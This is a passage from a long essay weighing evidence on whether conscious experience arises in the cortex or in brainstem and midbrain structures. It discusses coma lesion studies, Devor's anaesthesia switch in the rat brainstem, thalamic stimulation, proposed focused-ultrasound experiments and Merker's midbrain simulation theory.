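Grady and colleagues describe an early study in which the brainstem injuries that caused coma overlapped most in the upper pontine tegmentum, the core of the pons. Overlap alone can mislead, because strokes tend to damage the same places whether or not they cause coma. Fischer, Boes and colleagues (2016), in *A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions*, therefore compared 12 brainstem injuries that had caused coma with 24 that had not. They divided the brainstem into tiny cubes, tested whether damage to each one was associated with coma, and found an association in a small region towards the top, back and side of the pons.

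This region lies below the midbrain, where the structures that Merker credits with experience begin. In Merker's version of the subcortical account, too, the region must therefore be an enabling condition. Its cells may keep both the midbrain and the cortex active. If so, destroying those cells would cause coma whichever of the two produces experience.

Fischer and colleagues then looked at brain scans of healthy people. Activity in the coma region tended to rise and fall with activity in two areas of cortex, one in the insula and one in the anterior cingulate. In patients with disorders of consciousness, the connection between these two areas was disrupted more than other brain networks were. A defender of the cortical account could say that brainstem injuries cause coma by depriving these areas of support. But correlated activity doesn't show which area drives which, and unconsciousness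 may have caused the disconnection rather than resulted from it.

If the cortex produces experience, some injuries to the cortex should end it. *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem* (Snider, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) studied 171 Vietnam War veterans who had survived penetrating head injuries. In 151 of them, the damage was limited to the cortex and the white matter beneath it. Sixty-four of the 171 had not lost consciousness, 91 had lost it for less than a day and 16 for longer. Larger injuries and injuries to the left hemisphere were more likely to cause unconsciousness, but no particular spot was significantly associated with it.

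Snider and colleagues then used scans of 1,000 healthy people to see how activity at each injury site normally relates to activity in the coma region. The injuries most likely to cause unconsciousness were in places whose activity normally falls when activity in the coma region rises. This inverse relationship surprised them, and it isn't obvious why damaging such a place should switch off the brainstem's arousal system. Still, the brainstem was the only part of the brain whose connections to the injury sites predicted unconsciousness.

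This suggests that some cortical injuries cause unconsciousness by disturbing the brainstem. It doesn't rule out the cortical account, because the effect of size is what we would expect if experience needs enough cortex. The data are also crude. Medical staff typically saw the men about three hours after the injury, and counted them as unconscious if they looked unconscious and didn't respond to speech. The scans were done 35 years later. A bullet or shell fragment also shakes the whole brain, so a brief loss of consciousness may have little to do with where the wound was.

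The fuse comparison may be too simple. According to *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury*, researchers increasingly attribute coma to combined injuries across a network of deep structures rather than to the loss of one nucleus. The review describes experiments in which researchers injected the brainstem with a drug that narrows blood vessels, killing tissue in the arousal nuclei but sparing the cortex, the thalamus and the base of the forebrain. Early in recovery from coma, the arousal nuclei became more strongly connected to other structures below the cortex, including part of the thalamus and the striatum, the largest part of the basal ganglia. On the cortical account, these connections restored the cortex's power supply by another route, whereas on the subcortical account they may have restored part of what produces experience.

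### An anaesthetic switch in the rat brainstem

Most anaesthetists think that general anaesthetics spread through the blood and suppress nerve cells wherever they reach them. On this view, the drug causes unconsciousness by acting on the cortex, and prevents movement and responses to pain by acting on the spinal cord. Joseph Antognini and co-workers found support for this view in goats by using clamps and pumps to separate the blood supplies of the brain and spinal cord. The drug caused unconsciousness when it reached the brain. When it reached only the spinal cord, it made the muscles limp and relieved pain.

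Marshall Devor, a pain researcher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has argued for a different view since 2001. Devor and a colleague implanted fine tubes in rats and injected tiny amounts of the barbiturate pentobarbital at points in a grid covering the whole brain. They reported in *Reversible analgesia, atonia, and loss of consciousness* (Devor and Zalkind, 2001) that injections in one small zone, where the midbrain meets the pons, put the rats into a state like general anaesthesia. The rats went limp, stopped responding to painful stimuli and no longer rolled upright from their backs, and their EEG showed slow waves.

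They called the zone the mesopontine tegmental anaesthesia area. Each side of the brainstem has one, measuring roughly 1 by 1.5 by 2 millimetres, and injecting one side is enough to produce the effect. Baron and Devor (2023), in *From molecule to oblivion*, report that 10 nanolitres of pentobarbital, about a five-thousandth of a drop of water, can be enough, and calculate that this reaches at most about 1,900 neurons. Injections less than a millimetre off target had no effect, and neither did the same dose injected into a vein. The effect began within a minute or two, too fast for the drug to have seeped through the tissue to the cortex.

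If this area produced experience or powered it, destroying it should cause a coma. When Devor's group killed its cells, the rats stayed conscious and slept less. They also became much harder to anaesthetise. Baron and Devor say the rats needed nearly lethal doses of pentobarbital or propofol before they lost the ability to roll upright. Ketamine, which works differently, was as effective as before.

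It seems odd that a drug known for suppressing neurons has an effect that destroying them doesn't. Devor's group explain this with two kinds of cell, one of which normally restrains the other. The anaesthetic silences the restraining cells, so the others, called effector neurons, start firing and shut down much of the rest of the nervous system. To test this, the group gave effector neurons an engineered receptor that responds to an otherwise largely inert drug. *Anesthetic loss of consciousness induced by chemogenetic excitation of mesopontine effector neurons* (2022) reports that exciting these neurons put the animals into an anaesthetic state, while inhibiting them had no obvious effect.

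So the area is more like an off switch. It is neither a power supply nor a source of experience, and Baron and Devor stress that it is not the "center of consciousness". The important question for the dispute is what the switch turns off.

Effector neurons send fibres up to the zona incerta, the basal forebrain and parts of the thalamus, all of which influence large areas of cortex. Other fibres run down towards the spinal cord. In Baron and Devor's own model, firing in the upward pathways suppresses the cortex. In *Loss-of-consciousness*, a later paper from the same group, Ibraheem, Vaso and colleagues (2025) say that their theory and the standard view both place the effects of anaesthesia in widely scattered structures, from the cortex to the spinal cord. The two views differ on how the drug's influence reaches those structures. A defender of the cortical account can therefore accept everything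 Devor's group found and say that the switch works by turning off the cortex.

The rats may not be unconscious. The fibres that run down towards the spinal cord could stop an animal moving or reacting to a pinch while it was still aware, as people with locked-in syndrome are aware but can't move. The 2001 paper says only that the rats "presumably" lost consciousness. By 2023 the group had not checked whether the rats formed memories during the injections, which might have helped to show whether they were aware. On the other hand, the drugs reliably make people unconscious, and destroying the area protects rats against them.

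EEG recordings show that after an ordinary injection of pentobarbital into the body, the rat's cortex produces continuous slow waves. After an injection into the anaesthesia area, slow waves alternate with periods when cortical activity looks much as it does in a waking animal, yet the rat stays limp. If the rat has no experience during those periods, then a waking rhythm in the cortex is not enough for experience, which would be a problem for simple versions of the cortical account. But the same rhythm appears in REM sleep, when people often dream. The rats might also be dreaming, and they can't report whether they are.

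Other laboratories have reproduced part of this work. Baron and Devor cite two groups that also induced unconsciousness with barbiturates in the area, but in 2005 one of these groups found that propofol there relieved pain without causing unconsciousness. Baron and Devor say they have consistently induced unconsciousness with propofol, and have no obvious explanation for the difference. *Regional knockdown of NDUFS4 implicates a thalamocortical circuit mediating anesthetic sensitivity* reports an experiment on the corresponding area in mice, where researchers disabled a gene that cells need for normal energy production. The six treated mice became more sensitive than seven controls to the inhaled anaesthetic isoflurane, but not to halothane. The drugs and the intervention differ from Devor's, so the experiment is only weak evidence about his model, but it suggests that the area's importance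 depends on the drug.

Some anaesthesia researchers also doubt that loss of consciousness under anaesthesia starts in the brainstem. *Top-down mechanisms of anesthetic-induced unconsciousness* accepts that several anaesthetics activate a sleep-promoting area in the hypothalamus, as they would if anaesthesia used the brain's sleep circuits. But it argues that the evidence for shared circuits is far from conclusive, and that anaesthetics can cause unconsciousness without depending on the main sleep and wake centres below the cortex.

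Ibraheem and colleagues point out that the anaesthesia area lies close to the place where injuries cause coma in people, and doubt that this is a coincidence. But destroying the area in rats doesn't cause a coma, most likely because the human injuries involve different cells. The group used a toxin to kill cells in one small area, while a stroke or a blow also destroys neighbouring cells and fibres passing through. Brainstem cells that keep the brain awake could lie beside cells that shut it down. Ibraheem and colleagues mention a region just below the anaesthesia area where the same kind of drug makes animals more wakeful.

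### From an off switch to a theory of consciousness

Devor and colleagues make claims that go beyond what the anaesthesia experiments show. *Searching in the wrong place* (2022) suggests that the cortex sends processed information to a "consciousness generator", perhaps in the brainstem. *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem* (Baron and Devor, 2022) argues that this generator evolved first, and that the cortex expanded later because it could do the heavy computation needed to supply the generator with better information.

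Baron, Minert and Devor (2025), in *Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience*, start from pain because it seems to need little computation. Recognising a face takes a great deal of processing, which the cortex provides, but they say that the message of pain, to fight or flee, is already available at the first connection between nerve cells in the central nervous system. They propose that raw consciousness began with pain, in circuits below the cortex, and that the cortex began to send input to those circuits much later.

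On this theory, the power-supply metaphor is the wrong way round, since the cortex supplies the brainstem. But the theory doesn't identify the generator. *Searching in the wrong place* calls it "still-enigmatic", and it can't be the anaesthesia area, because rats without that area are awake. Devor's group have found a place in the brainstem from which the whole system can be shut down. That is consistent with a generator nearby, but the place that shuts the system down doesn't have to be near the generator.

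Even if a circuit receives pain signals early, that also doesn't show that it feels pain. A signal good enough to trigger fleeing may be available very early, but so is the signal that makes someone pull a hand off a hot stove before they feel anything. Baron and Devor's better evidence is about how stimulation and damage affect people's pain, but it concerns feelings in particular, not the state of being conscious.

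### Waking the brain through the thalamus

The two accounts are hardest to tell apart in the thalamus, because even under the cortical account, experience may depend on loops between the thalamus and cortex. In 2020, Michelle Redinbaugh, Yuri Saalmann and colleagues reported that stimulating one part of the thalamus, the central lateral nucleus, could rouse macaques anaesthetised with isoflurane or propofol. At about 50 electrical pulses a second, the monkeys opened their eyes and moved, and activity in their cortex became more like that of a waking animal. They became unresponsive again when the current stopped.

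This is stronger evidence than a coma, because it shows that stimulating a small deep structure can restore wakefulness while the anaesthetic is still in the body. But the cortex returned to waking activity at the same time as the monkeys woke. The stimulation may have restored experience by restoring the cortex, but the thalamus also has connections with other deep structures, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. To find out, the researchers would have had to wake the monkeys while keeping the cortex suppressed.

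Studies of the human thalamus during conscious perception have a similar limitation. In a study of five patients published in 2025, the thalamus responded differently to seen and unseen patterns. The paper describes the thalamus as gating conscious perception through a loop with the frontal lobes. This is compatible with the thalamus controlling what reaches the cortex, where the experience then occurs, or with the loop as a whole producing the experience. The result counts against the idea that the thalamus only keeps the cortex switched on, because a constant power supply wouldn't distinguish one faint pattern from another. It doesn't show that the thalamus could produce any experience alone.

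Researchers have also begun to change activity in the thalamus with focused ultrasound. Freeman and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which the effect on perceptual decisions depended on the "duty cycle", the proportion of time the ultrasound was on. Low duty cycles made people's criterion stricter, while high duty cycles aimed at the ventral anterior thalamus raised their sensitivity. Only the rise in sensitivity suggests that more information about the stimulus was getting through, and it might have helped people guess correctly without changing what they experienced.

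The rest of the research on the thalamus is similarly mixed. *Thalamus and consciousness*, a systematic review, found six studies of one group of nuclei towards the back of the thalamus, five of which gave evidence that the group is involved in consciousness. But that evidence includes changes in rhythm as people lose and regain consciousness under anaesthesia, activity during absence seizures in rats, and a pathway involved when pentobarbital reaches the anaesthesia area. These findings all link the thalamus to changes in the level of consciousness, a link that both accounts predict.

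### How focused ultrasound could separate the accounts

A better experiment would change activity in the cortex and below it independently, in people who can say what they feel. Magnetic pulses and currents applied to the scalp can't reach deep structures selectively, and surgeons place deep electrodes only in patients who need them. Transcranial focused ultrasound can reach those structures from outside the head. A device on the scalp sends pressure waves through the skull that converge at one point, the only place where the pressure is high enough to change how neurons fire. Researchers don't fully understand how the waves affect neurons. Heat probably isn't the cause, because the intensities are too low. One leading explanation is that the vibration opens pressure-sensitive channels in the cell membrane.

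The smallest possible target is about one wavelength across. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a 500-kilohertz wave, which travels through tissue at about 1,500 metres per second:

wavelength = speed ÷ frequency = 1,500 ÷ 500,000 = 0.003 metres, or 3 millimetres.

A higher frequency would focus the ultrasound on a smaller area, but bone absorbs it more strongly. Skull weakens ultrasound by about 20 decibels per centimetre for each megahertz, so a centimetre of bone lets through a tenth of the energy at 500 kilohertz and a hundredth at 1 megahertz. Researchers therefore usually use frequencies below 1 megahertz.

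In practice the target is larger. Depending on the device, the focus can be tens of millimetres long, and uneven bone distorts it. Researchers can correct for some of this by taking a CT scan of the skull and using a device with hundreds of separately controlled elements. The whole human midbrain is only about two centimetres long, so a stretched focus could easily hit the periaqueductal grey and the arousal system together. A change in pain might then reflect only a change in alertness.

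Freeman and colleagues use pain to illustrate the basic problem. The feeling of pain might depend on activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, the periaqueductal grey, or both. Signals run in both directions between the two, so stimulating either one changes activity in the other, and if someone then feels pain, nobody can tell which activity produced it. Ultrasound might avoid this problem because researchers can, in principle, choose settings that excite one region and suppress another. They could also compare the timing of the stimulation with the timing of the feeling, or target the fibres that connect the two regions, though nobody has yet shown experimentally that ultrasound can modulate such fibres in people.

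Another of their proposals is to evoke an experience by stimulating one part of the brain while suppressing a second part. This could close a gap in the evidence from phosphenes, which may depend on signals from the visual cortex to the superior colliculus. Suppressing the colliculus while stimulating the visual cortex could show whether it contributes. The two accounts make different predictions about this experiment and about two concerning pain:

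| Experiment | Cortical account | Subcortical account |
|---|---|---|
| Evoke a phosphene from the visual cortex while suppressing the superior colliculus | The person still sees it | It should fade or vanish, if the colliculus is part of what produces visual experience |
| Activate pain circuits in the midbrain while suppressing the cortical areas involved in pain | The person feels no pain | The person still feels pain |
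| Stimulate below the cortex in someone who lost the feeling of pain through cortical damage | The feeling stays lost | The feeling can return |

Matthias Michel, a philosopher at MIT and a co-author, defends the cortical account and singles out the last experiment. He told Scientific American that he would be "blown away" if someone who had lost the sensation of pain through cortical damage regained it during subcortical stimulation. Daniel Freeman, who led the paper, suspects that pain may be produced below the cortex.

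Michel would have good reason to be surprised. The usual reply to experiments on deep stimulation is that the signals travel up to the cortex and produce the feeling there. That reply is much harder to defend when the relevant cortex is gone. The experiment would resemble Sprague's, except that a person could say whether it hurt, whereas the cats could only turn towards things.

Even after this result, defenders of the cortical account could argue that the restored pain came from surviving areas of cortex that the stimulation had reached. Surviving visual areas may similarly explain some of what blindsight patients can do. Researchers could test this argument by also suppressing the areas that the stimulation reached, but each added target would make the experiment harder to do and to interpret. The result would still count heavily against any theory on which the damaged area produces the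 feeling of pain.

A failure to restore pain would be much less informative. The ultrasound might have missed its target, or suppressed cells that the researchers meant to excite. Freeman and colleagues say results vary too much between studies to conclude firmly which settings excite neurons and which suppress them. For example, people saw light when their visual cortex was stimulated in one study, but not in a later one. Surgeons have also stimulated the periaqueductal grey to treat pain, so activating it might relieve pain instead of causing it. Suitable patients may also be hard to find, since Baron and Devor argue from the outcomes of cortical damage that pain doesn't depend on the cortex.

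Ultrasound also has practical problems. People may hear the device, and the sound itself can change brain activity, so researchers need masking sounds or a convincing sham. The effects can also outlast the stimulation. In one study of monkeys, 40 seconds of ultrasound changed brain activity for more than an hour. A lasting effect is useful for suppressing an area during a long test, but it makes switching quickly between conditions in the same person difficult.

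There is some evidence that ultrasound can affect people's level of consciousness. Freeman and colleagues mention pilot studies in which it increased arousal in patients in a minimally conscious state, who show only slight or intermittent signs of awareness. One of these studies targeted the thalamus. As with the monkeys, these patients may improve because their cortex becomes more active. Increasing their arousal is therefore a less decisive test than restoring a feeling when the cortical area for it is missing.

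Nobody has yet announced results from the experiment Michel describes. According to *This new tool could tell us how consciousness works* (MIT News, 2026), Freeman and Michel plan to start with the visual cortex and then move on to the frontal cortex.

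## How could the upper brainstem produce experience?

If stimulating the brainstem could bring back a lost feeling, we would know that something below the cortex can produce feelings, but not how. Merker proposed a mechanism in 2007. Every animal has to solve the problem of what to do next, and he claims that the vertebrate brain's way of solving it is what we call experience.

Merker thinks consciousness depends on how a nervous system is arranged, not on how large or complex it is. One of his examples is a jellyfish that uses sensory information to steer itself. He sees no reason to think it feels anything, but he attributes this to the arrangement of its nerve net, not to its simplicity. His theory therefore has to specify an arrangement and explain why a brain with that arrangement would have experiences.

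### Needs, targets and actions

Food, water, shelter and mates are rarely in the same place, and an animal can usually pursue only one of them at a time. It therefore has to keep deciding what it needs most, what to aim at and what action to take. Merker calls these motivation, target selection and action selection, which together form his "selection triangle".

Each of the three choices affects the others, although a brain could make them separately. The best target depends on the animal's needs, position, movement and remaining energy. An urgent need may not be worth acting on if nothing nearby would satisfy it.

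To use invented numbers, an animal's thirst might be 0.8 and its hunger 0.6. Reaching the water would take 0.5 units of time and effort, and reaching the food would take 0.1.

| Option | Need | Cost | Need minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Food | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If the animal pursues its strongest need, it goes for the water, but if it weighs needs and costs together, it goes for the food. In the second case, its choice can change as it moves. If it wanders towards the water until reaching it costs only 0.2, and the food still costs 0.1, water scores 0.6 and food 0.5, so the animal goes for the water although it is no thirstier than before.

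The sums in the illustration are easy because everything is on one scale. Real brains get information about the surroundings, the limbs and the state of the blood in very different forms, and every movement also changes the signals from the senses. Weighing all this together requires a common framework in which needs, targets and possible movements can quickly influence one another. Merker argues that vertebrates evolved one because it saves time and effort. He concedes that animals could probably choose their actions without it, and that nobody knows how much less efficient they would be.

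### Where the signals meet

Merker places this framework in the roof of the midbrain. The superior colliculus supplies the targets through its stacked maps of where things are. The hypothalamus sends signals about needs to the middle and deep layers of the colliculus, some directly and others through the periaqueductal grey, which lies just beneath the deep layers and exchanges signals with them. The basal ganglia send signals about action through the substantia nigra, whose fibres end in the middle layers.

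All three kinds of signal therefore reach the same small block of tissue, but what happens to them there is less certain. The colliculus might weigh them and choose a target, or it might mostly carry out choices made elsewhere. Merker argues that its inputs are too varied for any one of them to determine the result, but accepts that the question needs more evidence.

Merker gives a supporting role to the zona incerta, a region beneath the thalamus that is connected to about 50 other structures, from the spinal cord to the olfactory bulb. Many of its cells inhibit one another. He proposes that competing demands suppress each other there until one prevails, and that the outcome then goes to the colliculus.

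### A simulated body in a simulated world

In Merker's theory, the midbrain weighs these signals by running a simulation. The simulation contains a model of the body inside a model of the surroundings, both in the same spatial coordinates, and the animal's needs bias what happens in it. Merker uses "simulation" to mean a model of the present, not imagination or planning. The brain constantly updates this model, which has to be accurate to be useful.

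When you turn your head, the image of the room sweeps across your retinas, but the room seems to stay still. According to Merker, the brain turns the modelled head and holds the modelled room steady, using signals including those from the balance organs of the inner ear. This makes it easier to control where you look. Merker (2013), in *The efference cascade, consciousness, and its self*, explains that the angle between your line of sight and an object in the model is also the angle through which your eyes and head must turn to face it. The eyes usually reach a target before the hand, so the same model can help guide much of what the body does next.

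The coordinates need a point of origin, and Merker puts it in the head of the modelled body, near its eyes. He thinks this is the position we seem to occupy when we are conscious. In experiments, people seem to see from a single point behind the bridge of the nose, even though they have two eyes. We seem to look out from there through an empty opening where the upper part of our face should be, although a real view from that point would show the inside of the skull. Merker takes this opening as a sign that the body and world we experience are a model. The point of origin itself never appears in the scene.

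The opening is a reasonable clue that we experience a model, but it doesn't show where in the brain the model is. Merker himself thinks the forebrain supplies the solid, three-dimensional objects in human experience. The midbrain's version would be much cruder, with targets appearing as "mere loci of motion in an otherwise featureless noise field".

Merker identifies the simulation with experience because of how it relates its parts. The point of origin, influenced by the animal's needs, acts as a subject that encounters the modelled body and world. These objects appear to the subject, but not the reverse. Merker regards this one-way relation as the main criterion for consciousness, so in his view it is enough to make a brain conscious, however crude the contents. The same reasoning could apply to invertebrates, and *The search for invertebrate consciousness* describes how Barron and Klein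 extended it to a region of the insect brain.

Merker uses breathing to illustrate how something enters consciousness. People breathe without noticing as long as the gases in their blood stay within normal limits. When those gases go far outside the limits, the person has a sudden, panicky feeling of suffocation. The person may then have to act on their surroundings, such as by clearing a blocked airway or climbing out of a pit full of carbon dioxide. Breathing now matters for choosing a target and an action, so on Merker's theory it enters the simulation as a feeling. Hunger and thirst are similar, because an animal can only deal with them by acting.

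The example shows that we tend to feel a bodily need when we have to act on it, but it doesn't show that the midbrain produces the feeling. The brainstem could detect the abnormal gases and signal the cortex, which could then produce the panic. Both accounts can explain why suffocation evolved to be so unpleasant.

### The bottleneck

Merker's other reason for looking in this region is that whatever the forebrain contributes to behaviour has to pass through the narrow junction between the midbrain and the region just above it. The highest motor neurons, the cells that drive muscles directly, are in the midbrain. Merker wrote in 2013 that, over the whole path from cortex to muscle, some 20 billion cortical neurons act through only about 100,000 motor neurons, a ratio of 200,000 to one.

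The cortex does many things at once, but coherent behaviour mostly consists of one action after another. The brain therefore has to discard or combine a huge amount of information between the cortex and behaviour. Merker thinks that the structures around the bottleneck do this because they evolved first. The distant ancestors of vertebrates had no cerebral hemispheres, so this region was the top of their brain. When the forebrain later expanded, it could send its results into a control system that already worked.

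The narrowness of the passage doesn't prove that decisions happen there. Fibres can run through a narrow space without combining their signals, and some go directly from the motor cortex to motor neurons in the spinal cord. The forebrain might make the decision and send down only the result. In commentary published with Merker's article, Barceló and Knight put the prefrontal cortex at the top of the hierarchy.

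Merker replies that the cortex doesn't always control behavior. If an insect stings a monkey that is reaching for a lever, the monkey may begin to pull its hand away before its prefrontal cortex has processed the sting. This is a good argument that the brainstem can overrule the cortex, but not that the brainstem feels the sting. Motor neurons are a bottleneck too, and that isn't a reason to think they are conscious. The bottleneck makes the upper brainstem a plausible place for choosing actions, but Merker still needs the simulation to connect this with experience.

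Merker argues that the upper brainstem, though small, is large enough to represent everything we experience. He cites a calculation that about 164,000 pixels would be enough to reproduce what one eye sees in black and white, at the full sharpness of human vision. From this he estimates that a few million neurons could represent the contents of all the senses together, and he says the superior colliculus has that many.

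In the same article, however, Merker suggests that human sensory awareness arises in the dorsal pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that receives signals from the colliculus and from many areas of cortex. In 2007 he had placed the parts of the thalamus that work with the cortex on the cortical side of the dispute, so by that definition the new location isn't subcortical. He still treats the colliculus as the base of the system, and a simpler version might still work without a cortex. But for people with intact brains, the revised theory is much closer to the view that experience depends on loops between thalamus and cortex.

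### A prediction about changes in experience

Merker proposed in 2007 that cortical activity becomes conscious when it is strong enough to engage the midbrain system. This leads to the testable prediction that this system should take part whenever one conscious content replaces another, even when the eyes don't move.

This would also give him another explanation for the evidence that visual awareness depends on feedback within the cortex. The cortical cells that send signals to the colliculus seem particularly suited to firing when input from earlier and later visual areas arrives together. Feedback might therefore matter because it helps signals from the cortex reach the midbrain.

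To support the prediction, Merker cites a 2006 brain-imaging study by Watkins and colleagues. People saw and heard the same things on every trial and kept their eyes on a central point, but experienced an illusion on only some trials. The superior colliculus was active when they were aware of the illusion. Merker also mentions research in which stimulating the colliculus counteracted change blindness, the failure to notice a change in a scene.

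The imaging result matches Merker's prediction, but one study can't show that something never happens. The colliculus might also have been responding to a change that had already taken place in the cortex. A stronger test would be to silence the colliculus and check whether people's experiences still changed.

Damage to the colliculus provides a rough version of that test, and the results pose a problem for Merker. Collerton and Perry note in their commentary that such damage generally impairs orienting, not consciousness. Merker had said in his article that macaques with damaged colliculi can still move their eyes to targets, though with less varied eye movements, and are harder to distract. He compares the brain to a well-organised army, which can keep fighting after losing its commander.

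The comparison works well as a point about control, but it makes the prediction harder to test. If experiences keep changing after the colliculus is destroyed, Merker can say that the rest of the midbrain system is enough. Rats with damage to the zona incerta don't show conspicuous problems either. Unless Merker specifies which damage would stop one experience from replacing another, almost any result will be compatible with his theory.

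Dreams raise a similar difficulty. The psychiatrist Ralf-Peter Behrendt objects that dreams keep changing while little information from the senses gets through, and he doubts that activity in the colliculus changes along with them. Merker replies that the colliculus doesn't only respond to signals from the eyes, and that its activity also varies with the stages of sleep. So the colliculus could be involved in dreams, but recordings from it during dreams that people later described would be much better evidence.

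### Coenen: the midbrain only wakes us

Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, agrees with Merker that the midbrain is enough for consciousness in the sense of being awake, but disagrees that it is enough for having experiences, which Coenen says requires the thalamus and cortex. Coenen compares the midbrain to a car's engine and the thalamus and cortex to the rest of the car, both of which are needed to drive.

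This is the power-supply view again. It is more common than Merker's proposal, but according to *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, current evidence doesn't rule his out.

Merker answers that he never meant wakefulness, and he agrees that a patient can be awake and have no experience. Coenen also describes the theory as one about the midbrain reticular formation, but Merker's three main structures are the colliculus, the periaqueductal grey and the substantia nigra, which surround it. Evidence that the reticular formation wakes the cortex doesn't show what those three structures do.

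Merker has a good answer to the charge that he confused wakefulness with experience, but it doesn't address Coenen's other claim, that experience needs the thalamus and cortex. Coenen's main argument for this claim is that they process and integrate sensory information. Merker could reply that the midbrain also integrates sensory information. Neither of them has shown that integrating it produces experience. The most direct evidence would come from people and animals that have lost most or all of the cortex. Coenen suggests that if children in this condition have some experience, surviving parts of the thalamus and cortex may be responsible.

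### Does the simulation have to be conscious?

Behrendt accepts that the midbrain may simulate reality and use the simulation to choose targets. But he objects that all of this could happen unconsciously, and that the simulation might become conscious only through the thalamus and cortex. He cites blindsight as an example of sensory information guiding action without awareness.

Merker replies by citing an experiment on the blindsight patient GY. For years GY said that he was aware of "something" in his blind field but that it wasn't like seeing. Stoerig and Barth (2001) asked him to compare it with artificial displays in the half of his visual field where he sees normally, and the comparison showed that the experience was visual. Merker adds that the colliculus might plausibly support such a crude percept. But the percept might equally have depended on GY's surviving visual cortex, so the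 experiment weakens the objection from blindsight but gives little support to Merker's theory.

Michel, the philosopher who would be surprised if brainstem stimulation restored lost pain, also argues more generally against inferring experience from function. Grilo (2026) presents an AI-written summary of Michel's paper *Consciousness doesn't do that*, and Michel approved the summary. The paper begins with "The List", the abilities that researchers often treat as signs of consciousness in animals. They include learning from rewards, combining information from different senses, trading off motives, planning and play. The selection triangle combines information from the senses and trades off motives, so the argument applies directly to it.

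Some abilities are on The List because it seems obvious that they need consciousness, and Michel gives three reasons to distrust this impression:

- A conscious feeling may accompany a response without causing it. When a car comes at you and you freeze, fear seems to be the cause, but an unconscious system for detecting threats might have produced the response.
- A mental state may be conscious and useful without being useful because it is conscious. Many people seem to remember the angle of a line by picturing it. People who say they have no mental images do just as well.
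- We can't notice our own unconscious abilities. A diner who decides against a hamburger is aware of the self-control involved, but unconscious self-control might have stopped the thought of the hamburger from coming up at all.

The suffocation example is open to the same criticism. Someone gasping for air feels panic and struggles, but the brainstem might cause the struggling whether or not it also causes the panic.

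### Signal strength

Other abilities are on The List because of experiments. Researchers typically hide a picture with a mask or make it very faint until people stop reporting that they see it. If people then can't use the picture for some task, the researchers conclude that the task needs consciousness.

Michel argues that these experiments don't separate consciousness from signal strength, meaning how well someone can tell one stimulus from another. This differs from the stimulus's physical strength, since attention can make a sound easier to distinguish without making it louder. Most methods of making a stimulus unconscious also weaken the signal, as Freeman and colleagues acknowledge. The participants may therefore fail because they have too little information, not because they lack an experience.

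Harder tasks also need stronger signals. Michel says he could match an Olympic weightlifter at lifting 20 grams but would lose badly at heavy weights. Similarly, a weak signal may be enough for an easy task but not a difficult one, which makes it look as though only the difficult task needs consciousness.

Michel's main example is trace conditioning, in which a person or animal learns that a tone predicts something else, such as a puff of air to the eye, with a short gap between the two. Distracted people can learn the connection when there is no gap but not when there is one, and many researchers concluded that learning across the gap requires awareness. But animals have shown trace conditioning during sleep and even under anaesthesia. Michel thinks distracted people fail because distraction weakens the signal from the tone and the gap makes the task harder.

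He gives a similar account of learning which actions bring rewards. One group found that people couldn't learn this from images that masking had made invisible, and concluded that such learning requires consciousness. But rats' spinal cords can learn this way when severed from the brain, and so can headless cockroaches. Monkeys with blindsight have also learned to look for a hidden target using cues they apparently didn't know had appeared. The monkeys are weaker evidence than the spinal cords, because Phillips and others dispute that blindsight is unconscious.

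Michel recommends comparing conscious and unconscious conditions in which people perform equally well on a basic test of perception. When researchers matched GY's accuracy in his normal and blind fields, he was still worse at betting on his answers in the blind field. This suggests that judging one's own accuracy may depend on consciousness. Such experiments are laborious, and Freeman and colleagues say the conditions often differ by only a few percentage points in how often people report seeing something.

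Researchers can also look for cases where a stronger signal makes performance worse. In the task where GY had to give the opposite of the correct answer, he made more mistakes in his blind field as the contrast increased, which a weak signal can't explain. Michel concludes that overriding an automatic response to follow a new rule may also need consciousness.

These are very different from the abilities that Merker relies on. Michel shows only that we have no good evidence that weighing needs, targets and actions requires consciousness, not that an animal can do it unconsciously. This doesn't refute Merker, who doesn't claim that such weighing requires consciousness and says that behaviour alone can never settle whether something is conscious. It does mean that he can't use the brainstem's skill at making decisions as evidence that it has experiences. His remaining evidence is the resemblance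 between the simulation and our own experience, but the cortex may contain a model with the same structure.

### Schwitzgebel's objection

Schwitzgebel (2026) argues in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* that signal strength may be part of consciousness. If so, controlling for it would remove some of what researchers want to study.

Both sides use an analogy with height. It would be absurd to test whether being tall helps at basketball by comparing only people whose bones are the same length, since long bones are most of what makes people tall. Michel replies that consciousness and signal strength can vary independently, as they seem to in blindsight, so they can't be the same thing. Schwitzgebel answers that height can also change while bone length stays the same. People are a centimetre or two taller in the morning than at night because the tissue between their bones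 compresses during the day, but bone length is still a component of their height.

Whether signal strength is a component of consciousness depends on which theory is right. According to global workspace theory, being conscious means being broadcast for uses such as reporting, remembering and planning. If telling stimuli apart is one of those uses, then controlling for signal strength controls for part of consciousness. In that case, Michel's method would be reliable only if the theory were false, so using it to argue against the theory would be circular.

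Michel responds in the comments on Schwitzgebel's post that his case against The List needs only a weaker claim. If researchers studied unconscious vision by telling people to close their eyes, they would conclude that every visual ability requires consciousness. Heavy masking has a similar flaw, and studies that preserve more of the signal have found abilities that masking studies missed. He also argues that the gap between accuracy and awareness in blindsight is far larger than the daily change in someone's height.

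Schwitzgebel agrees with almost all of this but argues that Michel hasn't shown that signal strength is separate from consciousness. Both seem to be right about their main point. Michel's weaker claim is enough to undermine experiments in which the unconscious signal was nearly useless. But if signal strength is part of consciousness, experiments that match it exactly between conscious and unconscious conditions will underestimate what consciousness does.

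*Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reviews experiments that tried to rule out explanations based on signal strength. Awareness was most clearly linked to the control of attention, and the evidence linking it to judging one's own performance was narrower. People could still connect a simple feature with its location, and retrieve the connection, without being aware of it.

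These results give Merker's theory mixed support. Connecting a feature with a place is a simple kind of integration, and it apparently doesn't require experience. But controlling attention resembles choosing a target in many ways, and choosing targets is the role Merker gives the colliculus. Thorat and Chopra warn that awareness and control might occur together only because strong signals cause both. The cortex also helps control attention, so the link between awareness and control would support Merker only if disrupting the colliculus made people less aware of something they could still distinguish as well as before.

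## Are feelings generated below the cortex?

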